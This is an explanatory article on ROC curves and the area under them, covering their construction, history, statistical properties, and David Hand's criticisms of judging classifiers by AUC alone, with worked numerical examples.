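# ROC Curves, the Area Under Them, and David Hand's Case Against Judging Classifiers by a Single Number

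## What does a ROC curve show, and how is it drawn?

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how well a two-class classifier, such as a blood test, credit score, spam filter or neural network, tells its two classes apart at every possible decision threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of actual positives that the classifier catches, and the horizontal axis shows the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags as positive. Radiologists, psychologists, credit analysts and machine-learning researchers all draw these curves, and many of them rank classifiers solely by the area under the curve (AUC). The statistician David Hand objects to ranking classifiers this way, and both his objections and the replies to them depend on details of how the curve is built.

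### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Many classifiers begin by giving each case a score. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces a number between 0 and 1. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that, strictly speaking, it becomes a classifier only when someone adds a rule for turning that number into a decision. The usual rule is to set a threshold and call every case that scores above it positive and every other case negative. "Positive" is the label for whatever one is looking for, such as a tumour or a fraudulent payment. The score need not be a probability, as long as higher scores point towards the positive class.

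Take a small invented example, classifier A, and ten test cases whose true class we know. The five positives score .95, .85, .70, .60 and .35. The five negatives score .80, .55, .45, .30 and .10. With the threshold at .50, classifier A calls six cases positive, and four of those six really are. Setting the true class against the classifier's call gives a two-by-two table known as the confusion matrix:

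| | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 4 true positives (hits) | 1 false negative (a miss) | 5 |
| Actual negatives | 2 false positives (false alarms) | 3 true negatives | 5 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of actual positives that the classifier calls positive. Here it is 4/5, or .80. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it calls negative, here 3/5, or .60. The false positive rate (FPR) is one minus specificity, or .40. Prevalence is the share of positives in the population where the classifier is used. In this test set it is 5/10 only because of how we put the sample together; in a screening programme for a rare disease it might be well under 1%.

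Once the class totals are fixed, the table's four cells contain only two free pieces of information, one per row. For example, a sensitivity of .80 implies a miss rate of .20. Both rows matter. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes" to all of them. The score of 100% is no evidence of memory, because someone with total amnesia who always said yes would get it too. Only mixing new faces in with the old ones can reveal this habit. Similarly, any classifier reaches perfect sensitivity if its user sets the threshold low enough, but the resulting false positives appear in the other row.

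### Lowering the threshold one case at a time

Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and so one point on the graph. The ROC curve plots the points for all thresholds. The threshold starts above the highest score, where classifier A labels nothing positive, and moves down. The rates change only when it passes a score. When it passes a positive, sensitivity rises by one fifth, since there are five positives, and the curve steps up. When it passes a negative, the false positive rate rises by one fifth and the curve steps right.

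| Threshold | Case just passed | Step | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | start | 0 | 0 |
| .90 | .95, positive | up | 0 | .2 |
| .82 | .85, positive | up | 0 | .4 |
| .75 | .80, negative | right | .2 | .4 |
| .65 | .70, positive | up | .2 | .6 |
| .58 | .60, positive | up | .2 | .8 |
| .50 | .55, negative | right | .4 | .8 |
| .40 | .45, negative | right | .6 | .8 |
| .32 | .35, positive | up | .6 | 1 |
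| .20 | .30, negative | right | .8 | 1 |
| .05 | .10, negative | right | 1 | 1 |

Ten cases give ten steps and, with the starting corner, eleven points. Lines joining the points form a staircase from the bottom left of the unit square to the top right. The thresholds in the first column are arbitrary within limits. For example, any value from .85 up to but not including .95 would work as well as .90.

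A computer draws the curve the same way. Fawcett (2003), in *ROC Graphs*, a tutorial written at Hewlett-Packard for data-mining researchers, points out that recounting the whole confusion matrix at each threshold is wasteful, because a case classified as positive at one threshold stays positive at every lower one. The computer can instead sort the cases once, from highest score to lowest, and go down the list keeping a running count of each class.

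That walk must be adjusted when several cases share a score. Suppose a coarser version of classifier A gave .60 to the three cases that now score .70, .60 and .55, two positives and a negative. No threshold can separate them. If the sorting routine listed the positives first, the curve would go up two steps and then right, passing through (.2, .8). If it listed the negative first, the curve would go right and then up, passing through (.4, .4). The difference between these routes depends only on how the routine ordered the tied cases, not on the classifier. Fawcett therefore plots a new point only after counting all the cases with the same score. The curve then runs straight from (.2, .4) to (.4, .8), halfway between the higher route and the lower one. The slope of this segment is 2, the fraction of all positives that are in the tie (2/5) divided by the fraction of all negatives that are in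 it (1/5).

Each point along the slope is the average result of calling the tied cases positive at random with some fixed probability. For example, a user who tossed a fair coin for each of the three tied cases would land, on average, at the midpoint, (.3, .6). Decision trees often produce such ties because they sort cases into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and give every case in a leaf the same score. Each leaf with a distinct score therefore adds one segment to the curve. A classifier that outputs only labels, without scores, yields a single point rather than a curve.

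### The corners

Every classifier's staircase starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1), however good or bad the classifier is. At (0, 0), the threshold is above every score, so the classifier calls nothing positive and has no true or false positives. At (1, 1), it calls everything positive, so it catches every positive case and wrongly flags every negative one.

At the top left corner, (0, 1), a classifier catches every positive and raises no false alarms. A curve passes through this corner only if some threshold has every positive above it and every negative below. Classifier A has no such threshold, because one of its negatives scores .80 and three of its positives score less. One point is better than another if it lies up and to the left, with at least as many hits and no more false alarms. The point at threshold .58, (.2, .8), is therefore better than the one at .50, (.4, .8), which catches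 the same four positives but raises one more false alarm. If one point has more hits but also more false alarms, the choice between them depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Fawcett calls the lower left of the graph "conservative", since a classifier there calls a case positive only on strong evidence, and the upper right "liberal". The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) marks performance no better than chance.

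Particle physicists often put TPR on the horizontal axis and specificity on the vertical, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) explain in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. This moves the perfect corner to the top right. Some plots show 1/FPR instead of specificity, which makes very good classifiers easier to tell apart.

### Only the order of the scores matters

The scores are used only to sort the cases, so any change to them that keeps the order also keeps the curve. Squaring all of classifier A's scores, for example, turns .95 into .9025 and .10 into .01 but produces the same staircase. The threshold that goes with each point does change. A threshold of .50 gives (.4, .8) on the original scores but (.2, .4) on the squared scores, because some cases, such as the positive whose score fell from .70 to .49, no longer reach it. To get (.4, .8) again, the user has to square the threshold as well, to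 .25.

The ranking of positives and negatives is therefore enough to draw a classifier's curve, without the scores. Classifier B, a second invented example, ranks five positives (P) and five negatives (N), from the highest score down, as P N P P P P N N N N. Its curve starts at (0, 0) and goes up to (0, .2), right to (.2, .2), up four steps to (.2, 1), and then right along the top edge to (1, 1).

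Because the ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases, it doesn't show whether a score of .70 means a 70% chance of being positive. Fawcett gives an example of ten cases scored by naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. All six positives score above .999, and the four negatives score about .68, .51, .49 and .45. Every positive outranks every negative, so the ROC curve is perfect, running straight up the left edge and along the top. Yet a user who treats the scores as probabilities and cuts at .5 gets two of the ten cases wrong, because .5 is a bad threshold for these scores. The curve shows the results that the ranking makes possible, but someone still has to choose a threshold that achieves them. For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare two different kinds of classifier at a common threshold, since a score of .5 from one may bear no relation to a score of .5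 from the other.

### Two distributions and one curve

There is a more general way to describe the construction, which also covers scores that vary continuously. Let F₊(t) be the share of positives that score t or less, and F₋(t) the share of negatives that do. These are the cumulative distributions of the scores in the two classes. The classifier calls positive whatever scores above t, so

TPR(t) = 1 − F₊(t) and FPR(t) = 1 − F₋(t).

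For classifier A at t = .50, one positive in five and three negatives in five score .50 or less, which gives back 1 − .2 = .8 and 1 − .6 = .4. As t falls, the pair (FPR(t), TPR(t)) traces the curve. When the scores are continuous one can get rid of t altogether and write

TPR = 1 − F₊(F₋⁻¹(1 − FPR)).

To find the true positive rate at a given false positive rate, we set the threshold so that exactly that share of the negatives score above it, then measure the share of the positives that also do. The curve plots only these two rates, so it doesn't show the thresholds or the scale of the scores.

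Flach (2016) gives an example with two normal distributions of scores in the encyclopedia entry *ROC Analysis*. Negatives have a mean score of 0, positives have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1, midway between the means, gives a TPR of .84 and an FPR of .16. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the TPR to .98 and the FPR to .50. The curve through these points is smooth, and its slope at any threshold is the height of the positives' distribution there divided by the height of the negatives'. A staircase like classifier A's is a rough estimate of such a curve, and it gets smoother as the test set grows.

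Wixted's account of the memory test uses the same two pairs of numbers. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also says yes to half of the new ones. If memory strength follows two normal distributions of equal spread, the two participants have equally good memories, even though their average accuracy on old and new faces is 84% for the first and 74% for the second. Both are on the same ROC curve, with old and new faces about two standard deviations apart, and their accuracy differs because the second has a lower threshold for saying yes. This argument depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, since one pair of rates per person is not enough to draw a curve. More points per participant, from different thresholds, would test the assumption.

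### What happens when prevalence changes

Prevalence appears nowhere in the formulas above. Sensitivity comes from the positives alone and the false positive rate from the negatives alone, so changing the mix of the two leaves both rates where they were. To see this in numbers, give classifier A ten copies of each negative and keep the five positives:

| Classifier A at threshold .50 | 5 positives, 5 negatives | 5 positives, 50 negatives |
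|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 9% |
| True positives / misses | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| False alarms / true negatives | 2 / 3 | 20 / 30 |
| TPR | .80 | .80 |
| FPR | .40 | .40 |
| Share of all calls that are right | 70% | 62% |
| Share of positive calls that are right | 67% | 17% |

No point on the curve has moved, but where four out of six positive calls were right before, now only four out of twenty-four are. Fawcett ran the same kind of comparison on two classifiers, multiplying the negatives by ten. The ROC curves stayed the same, while measures that combine counts from both classes changed sharply. Large and shifting imbalances are common enough for this to matter. Fawcett mentions problems in which one class outnumbers the other a million to one, and fraud rates that vary widely from month to month.

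The curve stays the same only if the scores within each class are distributed as before. Copying negatives guarantees this, but real changes in prevalence often alter the distributions. Suppose a hospital has tested classifier A on patients with advanced disease and now uses it to screen the public. Screening adds five positives with a milder form of the disease, who score .65, .52, .40, .25 and .20. At a threshold of .50 the classifier detects two of them, so its sensitivity over all ten positives drops from .80 to .60, which lowers the curve. The negatives may also change, with the opposite effect on the curve. If most of the people who come for screening are plainly healthy and score very low, the false positive rate falls at every threshold.

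The condition also tends to fail when the features used in the score are causes of the outcome instead of symptoms of it. For example, a lender's classifier might flag every applicant with an insecure job, in a population where 25% of those applicants default, compared with 5% of those with secure jobs. Among 400 applicants split evenly between the two groups, 60 default and 340 repay. The classifier flags 50 of those who default and 150 of those who repay, giving an FPR of .44 and a TPR of .83. Then a recession raises the share of applicants with insecure jobs to three quarters. Now 80 default and 320 repay, and the classifier flags 75 of those who default and 225 of those who repay. The point has moved to (.70, .94), which lies on a different curve, although the risk attached to each kind of job has not changed. When a disease causes the symptoms used in the score, it is more plausible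 that an epidemic adds patients similar to the earlier ones and leaves the curve unchanged.

Even where the condition holds, the estimated curve also varies from sample to sample. Howard and colleagues stress that any measure computed from a finite test set is a random quantity. With five positives, a single unusual case moves a stretch of classifier A's curve by a fifth of the graph's height. A rare class usually means few positives to test on, so low prevalence can make the estimated curve much rougher even if the true curve is unchanged.

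### From radar receivers to machine learning

The name comes from radio engineering, where someone has to decide whether the fluctuating voltage from a receiver is noise alone or noise with a signal in it. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out that problem in *The theory of signal detectability* (1954) and derived the best possible receiver for several cases. Their "receiver operating characteristic" plotted the probability of a hit against the probability of a false alarm.

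The ROC curve grew out of radar research and had its name by 1953, when the term first appeared in reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. Popular accounts usually date the curve to the Second World War and to radar operators watching for enemy aircraft, but the evidence for that is thin. Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), a blog post that works back through the early papers, found no ROC curve from the war years. Operators of Britain's wartime Chain Home radar judged the trace on the screen by eye. A 1950 book on threshold signals plots the success rate against signal strength but leaves out false alarms. In 1953 the British radar theorist Philip Woodward published a diagram of misses against false alarms, which is a ROC curve upside down. An earlier origin remains possible, because wartime work may well have gone unpublished, and the blog post cites a retired engineering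 professor who believes the idea does go back to the war.

It soon spread to psychology. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception, and John Swets and David Green extended it into a general theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli. Gustav Fechner had already treated sensation as a noisy measurement in 1860, so that people's mistakes in comparing two weights could be used to measure how different the weights felt.

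Radiologists faced much the same task as the radar operator, looking for a faint sign in a noisy image. McNeil, Weber and Harrison (1977), in *Use of signal detection theory in examining the results*, applied the curve to lymphangiograms, X-ray images of the lymphatic system, in patients with Hodgkin's disease. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, argued for the curve by pointing to the shortcomings of judging a diagnostic test by its accuracy or by a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values. By the time of *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993), a review for clinical chemists, the curve had also become a basic tool for evaluating laboratory tests.

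Machine learning researchers were late to adopt ROC curves. Fawcett names Kent Spackman, who used them to compare learning algorithms in 1989, as one of the first, and in 2003 still described their spread in the field as recent. By then, researchers were working more often on problems where one class is much larger than the other and some errors do more harm than others. Accuracy is a poor guide for such problems. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that labels every payment legitimate is right 99.9% of the time, but its point on a ROC graph is (0, 0).

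## What does the area under the curve measure?

The AUC is the share of the unit square that lies below the ROC curve. It is 1 for a curve through the top left corner and .5 for the chance diagonal. Classifier A has an AUC of .80 and classifier B has an AUC of .84. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half.

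### From area to pairs

Classifier A's staircase shows why the area and the probability are the same number. Its steps divide the unit square into 25 cells, five across and five up. The curve moves right one column when the threshold passes a negative and up one row when it passes a positive, so each cell corresponds to one pair of a positive and a negative. A cell lies under the curve if the curve climbs its row before crossing its column, which happens exactly when the positive scores higher than the negative. Each cell has an area of 1/25, so the area under the curve is the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by 25.

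| Negative's score | Positives that outscore it | Height of the curve | Area of the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 2 | .4 | .08 |
| .55 | 4 | .8 | .16 |
| .45 | 4 | .8 | .16 |
| .30 | 5 | 1 | .20 |
| .10 | 5 | 1 | .20 |
| Total | 20 of 25 | | .80 |

A tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair. In the coarser version of classifier A, two positives and a negative share the score .60, which makes two tied pairs. The curve crosses the two cells for these pairs diagonally, leaving half of their area below it. The total area under the curve therefore falls from 20/25 to 19/25, or .76.

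For scores that vary continuously the argument needs an integral. The area is

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR).

We can change the variable from the false positive rate to the threshold t. Since FPR(t) = 1 − F₋(t), lowering the threshold by a small amount dt adds f₋(t) dt to the false positive rate, where f₋ is the density of the negatives' scores. As t falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the false positive rate goes from 0 to 1. Hence

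AUC = ∫ (1 − F₊(t)) f₋(t) dt,

taken over all t. The factor 1 − F₊(t) is the chance that a random positive scores above t, and f₋(t) weights each t by how often negatives score there. The integral is thus the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative, P(S₊ > S₋).

This proof works for distributions of any shape. Hanley and McNeil (1982) stressed this point to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, because some radiologists distrusted ROC methods, which usually assumed bell-shaped distributions. The result came from psychology, where David Green and John Swets had studied forced-choice experiments. In these, an observer gets two stimuli, one pure noise and the other noise plus a signal, and has to pick the one with the signal. Green and Swets showed that the expected share of right answers equals the area under the observer's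 ROC curve.

Radiologists seldom look at images in such pairs, but one can build the pairs afterwards. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. There were 51 abnormal scans and 58 normal ones, which makes 2,958 pairs. The reader had rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 pairs, lower in 161, and the same in 310. Counting ties as half gives an area of .893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave .911. The first figure is lower because straight lines between a few points run below the curve, so a coarse rating scale tends to make the area too small.

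### Other readings of the same number

Statisticians computed the proportion of correctly ordered pairs long before anyone connected it with ROC curves. The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon test, checks whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another. Its statistic U counts the pairs in which the first group's value is higher, so with the positives as the first group, AUC = U/(n₊n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. We can compute U without comparing every pair by ranking all the cases from the lowest score to the highest, adding up the ranks of the positives, and subtracting n₊(n₊ + 1)/2, the smallest value this sum could take. Classifier A's positives have ranks 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 35. Subtracting 15 leaves 20 pairs, as before.

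Pair counting also works when the outcome has more than two values, such as the severity of a disease. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) develops a pair-counting measure that is equivalent to AUC for a two-valued outcome and to Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, for a continuous one.

The area is also the curve's average height. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes it as the average sensitivity when all values of specificity are regarded as equally likely. For classifier A, the sensitivities over the five columns are .4, .8, .8, 1 and 1, whose mean is .80. Because the columns are weighted equally, the four on the right supply .72 of the .80, even though they are irrelevant to a user who would never accept a false positive rate above .2. Some researchers therefore measure only part of the area.

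Hand adds a version for screening programmes, in which the user decides what share of the whole population to call in for further tests. If every share from none to all is equally likely, the average sensitivity is

π/2 + (1 − π) AUC,

where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, classifier A's average sensitivity on this footing is about .80. At 50% it is only .65, and a perfect classifier gets no more than .75, because a programme that calls in fewer people than have the disease must miss some of them.

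Credit analysts often report the Gini coefficient, G = 2AUC − 1. It is twice the area between the curve and the chance diagonal, so it runs from 0 for scores with the same distribution in both classes to 1 for perfect separation. It is also the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Classifier A has 20 pairs in the right order and 5 in the wrong order, so its G is .60. Classifier B's is .68. Because G rises with AUC, the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order.

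### Two normal distributions

If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a single quantity fixes the whole curve: the distance d between the two means, in standard deviations. The area follows from d in a few lines. Let negatives have mean 0, positives mean d, and both a standard deviation of 1. Draw one case from each class and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is again normal, with mean d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because both scores vary independently, so its standard deviation is √2. The positive wins when the difference is above zero, and therefore

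AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d = 0 the area is .50, for d = 1 it is .76, for d = 2 it is .92 and for d = 3 it is .98. The two participants in Wixted's memory test, with d about 2, both have an area of .92. Shown one old face and one new one side by side, either of them should pick the old one about 92% of the time, although their accuracy in the yes-or-no test differed.

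The formula can also be inverted to find d from the area. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses this inverse, d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), to simulate test data with a chosen area. An area of .80, like classifier A's, corresponds to a d of about 1.19.

When the spreads differ, the same subtraction gives

AUC = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/√(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

with μ for the means and σ for the standard deviations. Now very different curves can have the same area. Keep the negatives at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Positives with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 give an area of .76, and so do positives with mean 1.58 and standard deviation 2. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, the narrower group has a sensitivity of 26% and the wider one 49%, while at a false positive rate of 50% the narrower group is ahead, by 84% to 79%. As *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*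 (2018) notes, only equal spreads give a normal-model curve that bends the same way throughout. With unequal spreads part of it sags, and near one of the corners it dips below the diagonal.

### How precise is an estimated area?

Ten test cases tell us little about the area that classifier A would have on an unlimited supply of cases. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. With θ for the area,

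SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₊n₋).

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The terms with Q₁ and Q₂ are needed because the 25 pairs share cases and so are not independent. For example, the negative at .80 is in three of classifier A's five misordered pairs, and a different draw of that one case would have changed all three. If the pairs were independent, the first term would be enough and the standard error would be .08.

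One can count Q₁ and Q₂ in the data or approximate them from the area, θ. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distributions hardly affects the result, and suggested Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which are exact for exponential distributions. For θ = .80, Q₁ is .667 and Q₂ is .711. The numerator is then .16 + 4(.027) + 4(.071) = .551, and dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of .148.

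The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from .51 to 1.09, although the area cannot exceed 1. Sampling errors are lopsided when the area is close to 1 or the test set is small, and Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval then. The standard error still shows how little evidence there is, since Classifier A's ten cases estimate the area about as precisely as seven independent pairs would.

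Halving the standard error of the estimated area takes four times as many cases. In *powerROC*, Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025) recommend planning for a 95% confidence interval no wider than .10. They criticise the common rule of thumb of 100 positives and 100 negatives because the number needed varies with the area and the prevalence. For an area of .80, the rule gives an interval about .12 wide.

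#### Comparing two classifiers

Classifier B's area is .04 larger than classifier A's. To judge whether such a difference could be chance, we divide it by its own standard error, the square root of

Var(θ̂_A) + Var(θ̂_B) − 2Cov(θ̂_A, θ̂_B).

The covariance is zero if the two classifiers scored separate sets of cases. If they scored the same cases, it is usually positive, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The difference between the areas is then estimated more precisely than their separate variances would suggest. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the now-standard method for estimating both variances and the covariance without assuming any shape for the score distributions.

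Their method assigns each case the share of the opposite class that the classifier orders correctly against it. Suppose classifiers A and B scored the same ten cases. Both rank the same positive highest, and the same negative, which A scored .80, is responsible for the ordering errors in both rankings.

| Case, by classifier A's score | Mark under A | Mark under B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, .95 | 1 | 1 |
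| Positive, .85 | 1 | .8 |
| Positive, .70 | .8 | .8 |
| Positive, .60 | .8 | .8 |
| Positive, .35 | .4 | .8 |
| Negative, .80 | .4 | .2 |
| Negative, .55 | .8 | 1 |
| Negative, .45 | .8 | 1 |
| Negative, .30 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, .10 | 1 | 1 |

Within each class, the marks average to the area, .80 for A and .84 for B. The variance of an area is the sample variance of the positives' marks divided by n₊, plus that of the negatives' marks divided by n₋. For A this is .06/5 + .06/5 = .024, which gives a standard error of .155. For B the variance is .0272. The covariance between the two areas is calculated in the same way from the two columns of marks. It equals .018, mostly because of the negative that both classifiers rank too high. The difference between the areas therefore has a variance of .0152 and a standard error of .12. With two separate test sets, the standard error would have been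 .23. The ratio of .04 to .12 is about .3, far below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With ten cases this ratio is only a rough guide, because the test relies on a normal approximation for large samples.

Suppose two classifiers have true AUCs of .80 and .84 and are tested on separate sets of cases. By Hanley and McNeil's sample-size formula, a study would need about 730 positives and 730 negatives per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. For AUCs of .825 and .90, they give 176 of each. Testing both classifiers on the same cases can reduce these numbers considerably.

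Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, checked the formulas by simulation. Cleves drew normally distributed scores for 10 to 150 cases per class, 5,000 times for each combination of sample size, overlap and spread, and compared the estimated standard errors with the actual scatter of the areas. On continuous scores with at least 25 cases per class, the Hanley-McNeil formula, DeLong's method and an older method by Donald Bamber all gave standard errors close to the actual scatter. With fewer cases they tended to underestimate it, especially when the classes were well separated. On coarse rating scales the Hanley-McNeil formula usually overestimated it, so tests based on that formula would miss some real differences.

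#### The bootstrap

A computer can also estimate the scatter directly. It draws five positives at random from classifier A's five, putting each one back before the next draw, does the same with the negatives, and computes the area of the new sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the areas is the bootstrap standard error, which for classifier A is again .15. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes two ways to get an interval from the resampled areas. The first puts the bootstrap standard error into the usual symmetric formula, and the second takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the areas. The second interval can't go above 1. Resampling can't make up for kinds of cases that the test set lacks.

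Researchers often use these methods together. For example, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) computes its intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples, checks them against DeLong's intervals, and uses DeLong's test to compare models on the same images. All of these calculations treat the classifier as fixed, so they leave out the further variation that would come from retraining it on different data.

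### How the area replaced accuracy in machine learning

In the mid-1990s, machine-learning researchers mostly compared algorithms by accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, made an influential case for using the area instead. Bradley wanted a single number that did not depend on a threshold or on prevalence, and tested whether the area did better than accuracy in practice.

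The study compared six learning algorithms: two that build decision trees (C4.5 and the Multiscale Classifier), two neural networks (a perceptron and a multi-layer perceptron), nearest neighbours, and a quadratic discriminant function, which fits a normal distribution to each class. Variants of two of them brought the total to nine. Bradley tested them on six medical data sets of 113 to 768 cases each, covering cervical cells, bleeding after heart surgery, breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease (two sets, from different hospitals). He used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. He measured accuracy at each algorithm's default threshold. To draw the ROC curves, he varied the threshold or the assumed costs of errors to get 7 to 15 points per curve and joined the points with straight lines. He then averaged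 the areas under the curves from the ten tests.

The two measures mostly ranked the algorithms alike, but they disagreed sharply in places:

| Data set | Algorithm | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells | Perceptron | 85.0% | .978 |
| Cervical cells | Multiscale Classifier | 85.0% | .887 |
| Bleeding | C4.5 | 71.7% | .487 |
| Bleeding | Quadratic discriminant | 79.1% | .733 |
| Breast cancer | Perceptron | 72.2% | .945 |
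| Breast cancer | Quadratic discriminant | 94.2% | .982 |

On the bleeding data, C4.5 hardly ever predicted excessive bleeding. Its accuracy still looked respectable because only about a quarter of the patients had bled excessively, but its area of .487 showed that it ranked patients no better than chance. On the breast cancer data, the perceptron had low accuracy but an area of .945, so its scores must have ordered the patients well. Bradley took the low accuracy as a sign that no straight boundary could separate the classes, but the default threshold was probably responsible for much of it.

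Bradley then ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between algorithms are larger than chance would produce. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant on five of the six data sets, and the differences in AUC were significant on all six. The test statistic was larger for AUC on every data set except breast cancer. The Hanley-McNeil standard error agreed closely with the scatter of the areas over the ten test parts; the two averaged .0770 and .0771. Bradley recommended AUC over accuracy whenever a single number is wanted, on the grounds that tests using AUC were more sensitive, that AUC does not depend on threshold or prevalence, and that it is low for classifiers that guess at random or put everything in one class.

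The evidence for the area's greater sensitivity is weaker than it looks, because any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their cases. The ten results are therefore not independent, and the tests overstate the significance of differences between algorithms. Even a measure that reliably separates algorithms may not measure what a user needs. Bradley recognizes this and, for a particular application, advises fixing the required sensitivity and choosing the classifier with the best specificity at that point. Bradley reserves the area for cases where one needs a single figure or has not yet settled on a threshold.

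The area has remained in common use since then. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, describe it as a long-standing standard for comparing models, though they propose a replacement for some problems.

### What Hand grants, and the trouble with pairs

Hand, whose objections to the area are the best known, begins by conceding its merits. It is a single number, which makes comparison easy, and it has several intuitive interpretations. It is also objective, because the user has no parameters to set, so two researchers with the same data will get the same answer. Eight years earlier, *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Hand and Till, 2001) had called the area attractive because users need not specify misclassification costs, and had extended it to problems with more than two classes. This is a considerable convenience, since those costs are hard to determine even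 in banking. Hand's later criticism starts from the same feature, because one can read the area as an average of losses over a range of costs that nobody chose.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, raise a simpler objection to the pairwise reading. They argue that it has little to do with most classification problems, because cases seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. Cases usually arrive one at a time, or in groups whose make-up is unknown. A doctor deciding whether to treat a single patient gets little help from knowing that a random patient with the disease would outscore a random healthy one 80% of the time. That figure doesn't give the chance that this patient is ill or the number of mistakes that a given threshold would cause. It also stays the same when positives become rarer, as they did when we copied classifier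 A's negatives, even though a much smaller share of the positive calls is then right.

The objection does not affect the mathematics, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the area as a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. Hanley and McNeil made much the same distinction in 1982. They used the area to describe what an imaging method could potentially distinguish, and deliberately left the real mix of patients and the consequences of the two kinds of error to whoever makes the decision. On that view, a radiologist can properly use the area to judge whether a new scanner shows tumours more distinctly than an old one. But whether a hospital would make better decisions with the new scanner also depends on the hospital's patients, the threshold it uses and the harm each kind of error does.

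## What does the 45-degree line mean?

The 45-degree line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), called the chance diagonal, is where the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. A classifier on this line flags actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate, so its calls carry no information about the class. The area under the line is .50, but some curves with the same area run far from the line and are useful. People tend to read any area near .50 as a sign of guessing, which can therefore be a mistake.

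### Guessing, and scores that carry no information

Suppose a program ignores the details of each case and calls it positive with probability p. On average it flags a share p of the positives and the same share of the negatives, so its average position is (p, p). Raising p from 0 to 1 moves that position along the whole diagonal. In Wixted's memory test, the person with amnesia who says yes to every face is at (1, 1), and one who says yes at random to 70% of the faces would be near (.7, .7). With few cases, chance can put the result well off the line. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each of classifier A's ten cases lands exactly on the line only 25% of the time and above it 38% of the time.

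A classifier can also be on the line without any randomness. A hospital could score its patients by the last two digits of their record numbers, which are fixed but have the same distribution among the ill and the healthy. If F₊(t) = F₋(t) at every threshold t, then the true positive rate, 1 − F₊(t), always equals the false positive rate, 1 − F₋(t), and the curve is the entire diagonal. In a finite test set, the staircase deviates from the line. Flach contrasts this with a classifier that gives every case the same score. Its curve has only the two corner points, and the straight segment between them is exactly the diagonal, however small the test set.

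Even a good classifier's curve can touch the line at a single point. Classifier B ranks a positive first and a negative second, so its curve passes through (.2, .2). With the threshold set there, B does no better on these cases than flagging a fifth of them at random, even though its area is .84.

### What a positive call does to the odds

With prevalence π, the odds that a case is positive are π/(1 − π) before anyone runs the classifier. A positive call multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

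odds after a positive call = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR.

For classifier A at a threshold of .50, TPR/FPR is .80/.40, or 2, so a positive call doubles the odds that a case is positive. If 1% of the population is positive, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, and the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. At (.4, .4), which is on the line, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1%. A negative call multiplies the odds by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which is 1/3 for classifier A at this threshold and 1 anywhere on the line.

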